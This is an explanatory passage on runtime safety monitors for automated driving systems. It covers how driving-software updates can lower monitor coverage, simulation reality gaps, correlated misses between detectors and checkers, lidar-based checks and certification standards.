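An update to the driving software can make the ADS safer and the whole car more dangerous. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, produced an example in simulation. They were examining a tempting safety argument, which multiplies two separately measured numbers:

crash rate with the monitor = crash rate without it × (1 − coverage)

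Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevents. If the ADS alone would crash once every 10,000 km and the coverage is 99%, the car with the monitor crashes once every million kilometres. Measuring the ADS's crash rate and the coverage separately takes much less driving than measuring the combined crash rate directly. The calculation fails if a developer updates the ADS and keeps using the old coverage.

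Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in CARLA by trial and error and saved five versions during training. Their monitor was a hand-written program that tracked objects with lidar and braked when the car came too close to stop safely. Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor, each ending when the car crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the trips with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation.

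The table compares the second version with the fifth. Normal traffic consisted of 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| | 5 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
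| | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 2 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| | 5 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. Over a distance in which the second version would crash 100 times without the monitor, the monitor would prevent 75 crashes, leaving 25. The fifth version would crash 74 times over the same distance, and the monitor would prevent 44 of those crashes, leaving 30. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could already prevent.

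A developer who reused the second version's coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, 39% below the simulated car's 0.174. The monitor's false-alarm rate also changed with training. With twice as many vehicles, it was 0.4% for the first version and 0.8% for the fifth.

These drivers were far from ready for the road, as even the fifth version crashed about every two to three kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues followed a single course of training and report no error ranges, so the small difference in normal traffic could be chance. With the monitor, the fifth version was also safer than the first, third and fourth in every kind of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and do not claim that it is common.

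The fixed-rule monitor had its own sensor, so its coverage fell only because the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. A learned monitor has a further problem if it relies on the driving system's own outputs. FusionMonitor learned which planned paths and control commands come before Apollo's crashes, so an update to Apollo's planner could change those signals as well as the crashes.

Retraining the monitor after each update to the driving system would help, but a safer system produces fewer crashes to learn from. If an improved Apollo crashed in one highway run out of 30 instead of one in three, six hours of simulation would produce three or four collisions instead of 36.

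Salvi and colleagues designed their rule-based perception monitor to keep learning when developers retrain the object detector, instead of starting again. The monitor predicts the label of each new example before training on it. Its running accuracy is therefore measured only on examples it had not yet trained on, and developers could treat a drop after an update as a warning.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the ADS and the monitor together after every change. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in coverage from 76% to 57%, a developer would need to observe roughly 100 crashes with each version. At one crash per million kilometres, that means 100 million kilometres of driving per version, so most of this testing has to happen in simulation.

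### From simulated sensors to real ones

Every simulator approximates the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), this gap misleads developers in two ways. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. Other failures appear in simulation but would never happen on the road, and developers waste time on them. These false failures also harm a learned monitor, because it trains on them.

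The monitors described so far come from tests with different gaps:

| Test | Monitor | Sensor data | Can the car's actions change the scene? | What counts as danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | FusionMonitor, Structured Representation Probe | Simulated | Yes | Simulated collisions; for the probe, also rule violations and leaving the route |
| NeuroNCAP | RiskMonitor | Rendered from real recordings | Yes | Staged collisions |
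| nuScenes | RiskMonitor | Real | No | A plan that passes too close to a recorded road user |
| Small indoor robot | MarMot | Real | Yes | Leaving a taped track |

NeuroNCAP's images look more like a real street than CARLA's, but they are still synthetic.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real tests of the same driving software. They used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested one modular and one end-to-end system in matching scenarios, which they ran in four ways:

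- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving on the track but receiving simulated sensor data
- with the real car receiving real sensor data that also contained virtual obstacles
- entirely in the real world.

The software pasted virtual obstacles into the camera image. In the depth data, it kept the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel. A motion-capture system measured the car's position 100 times a second to keep the virtual obstacles in the right place.

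Pure simulation understated how much real drives vary, because its model of the car's movement was too ideal. Using the real car made the movement more realistic, but the car still drove differently because its sensor data was simulated. Differences in sensor data affected behaviour more than differences in movement, and only the tests that added virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the real-world failures. The tests used a small car on an indoor track, so they cannot show how large these effects would be at motorway speed.

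The result matters for EvoEye because Apollo's perception errors in that test come from CARLA's sensor data. Apollo might miss more objects in CARLA than on a real road, or different ones, and FusionMonitor learns from the resulting crashes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce real sensing and traffic.

To check whether a monitor's results in simulation hold on real roads, researchers need to compare its recall and false-alarm rate in matched simulated and real drives. More realistic images alone would not settle the question. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap and found that 94% report some measurement or validation. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, use measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even those studies do not necessarily show that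 a particular mismatch between simulation and reality changed a test result.

Results also differ between simulators. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), most failures that researchers find in one simulator do not recur in others. In its example, a car reaches its destination in three simulators, but a failure occurs on the way in two of them. Cheng and colleagues used only CARLA, so some of the patterns FusionMonitor learned may be specific to that simulator. Running Apollo and the trained monitor in a second simulator would be a cheaper first check than a road test.

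Repeated runs in a single simulator can differ too, as the 59 cm deviations in CARLA showed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes significant non-determinism in several commonly used simulators. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene, so two runs with identical settings could contain different traffic. A researcher who compares a simulated drive with a real one has to repeat the simulation several times, or they could mistake this variation for a reality gap.

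### Objects that perception missed

If Apollo misses a pedestrian, FusionMonitor has no direct evidence of the danger, because it reads Apollo's own list of detected obstacles.

A second detector can help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the perception system misses 2% of pedestrians and a separate checker misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both miss the same 0.2% of pedestrians. If the checker instead misses half of the pedestrians that the perception system misses, both miss the same 1%. The checker's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

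*Online Collision Risk Estimation via Monocular Depth-Aware Object Detectors and Fuzzy Inference* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that uses the same camera image as the car's object detector but finds objects from estimated distances. A neural network estimates the distance at every pixel. The checker then looks for sharp changes in distance, which often mark the outline of an object, and draws a box around each outline. It emphasizes nearby objects and subtracts the usual appearance of the road in front of the car.

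The checker compares its boxes with the detector's by measuring how much they overlap in the image and how much their distances differ. If the detector has no match for one of the checker's boxes, that box gets the worst value on both measures. Fuzzy rules, which allow a condition such as "high overlap" to be partly true, convert the averages of these measures into a risk score.

Liao and colleagues tuned the rules to predict a measure of detection error that they had previously linked to collision rates. For each real object, it is

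error = 1 − c · min(1, d / d′)

where c is the share of the object's area in the image that the detector's box covers, d is the true distance and d′ is the detector's estimate. If the box covers 80% of a pedestrian who is 10 metres away and the detector estimates 12.5 metres, the error is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36. An estimate of 8 metres would add nothing to the error, because a car that believes a pedestrian is closer will be more careful.

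The published counts allow a rough test of whether the checker and the detector miss the same objects. The table shows how many real objects in nuScenes scenes the checker found, both among those the detector had found and among those it had missed. Liao and colleagues added the noise, rain and snow to the images artificially.

| Condition | Found by checker when detector found the object | Found by checker when detector missed the object |
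|---|---|---|
| Normal | 881 of 1,180 (75%) | 382 of 1,279 (30%) |
| Image noise | 212 of 368 (58%) | 651 of 1,381 (47%) |
| Rain | 402 of 614 (65%) | 376 of 922 (41%) |
| Snow | 129 of 361 (36%) | 423 of 1,211 (35%) |
| Night | 148 of 795 (19%) | 149 of 495 (30%) |

In normal scenes, the two systems' misses were clearly correlated. Both missed the same 897 of the 2,459 objects, or 36%, compared with about 25% if their misses had been independent. Some objects are probably hard for any method that uses the same image, because they are small, partly hidden or the same colour as the background.

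The correlation almost disappeared in snow, where the checker found about a third of the objects whether or not the detector had found them. At night, the checker did better on objects the detector had missed. A correlation measured in good weather may therefore not apply in bad weather. The counts are only approximate, since they imply that the checker found 51% of the objects in normal scenes, while another part of the paper gives 37%.

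Averaging over objects can also hide a single serious miss. If the checker finds ten objects and nine match the detector's boxes perfectly, the average overlap is still 90% even if the tenth is a pedestrian the detector missed. Taking the maximum, as RiskMonitor-G does, would avoid this.

Liao and colleagues also let their monitor slow a car in a simulated valet-parking task. In one scenario, the detector failed to recognise a cow, and the monitor slowed the car in time. They say the car avoided more than 80% of collisions, but they do not report the number of runs or how often the car braked unnecessarily.

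### Checking perception with a second sensor

A checker with a different sensor is less likely to fail on the same objects. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, designed one that uses lidar. It divides the ground around the car into cells and uses the lidar to estimate whether each is occupied. An occupied cell outside every object that perception lists suggests that perception missed something, while a listed object with no occupied cells suggests a false detection.

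The checker also tests whether each object's movement is physically possible. In the earlier example, the front car drives at 15 m/s while perception reports 20. After a tenth of a second, the car is half a metre short of where the reported speed would put it. If that gap is larger than the measurement uncertainty, the checker flags the speed as wrong. It can also detect a jump in speed that would require impossible acceleration.

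A second sensor does not make the misses fully independent, because heavy rain can impair a camera and lidar together. The checker also discards lidar points that it assigns to the road surface, so it would miss a low object that it mistakes for road. The two systems will sometimes disagree because the checker is wrong. Buerkle and colleagues warn that the weakest of several redundant systems often determines how the whole car behaves. If the car brakes at every disagreement, a poor checker will make it brake often.

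RiskMonitor caught some dangers from undetected objects by reading a planner's internal signals. It has no additional sensor, so it cannot detect anything that left no trace in the planner's own sensor data.

### Standards and evidence from the road

Runtime monitors such as Waymo's are already on public roads, but the results for FusionMonitor, RiskMonitor and the Structured Representation Probe come only from simulation and recorded driving. Liang and colleagues say that a monitor must be validated in the conditions where the car will operate, along with the car's response to alerts, and that safety certification is a separate step.

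According to Liao and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and the standard ISO 21448 both require monitoring mechanisms in safety-critical autonomous systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component is faulty, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a cow. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. Buerkle and colleagues point out that the standard's requirements are hard to meet with the powerful processors that large neural networks need, so they made their checker simple enough to run on certified hardware.

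FusionMonitor is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, which could make its hardware easier to certify. But certified hardware ensures only that the processor calculates the score correctly, so the developer still needs evidence that the score predicts collisions.

Salvi and colleagues show how such evidence could enter an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They group images by conditions, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime, and count the perception errors in each group. They then add a margin for chance:

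Δ = z · √(γ · (1 − γ) / n)

where γ is the observed error rate, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 20 of 1,000 images contain an error, the observed rate is 2% and the margin is 0.9 percentage points, so the developer would assume a rate of 2.9%. The margin is too small if the images come from a few drives, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. It also says nothing about conditions outside the group. A rate measured in daytime cannot justify driving at night, and after an update to the perception software the developer has to measure it again.
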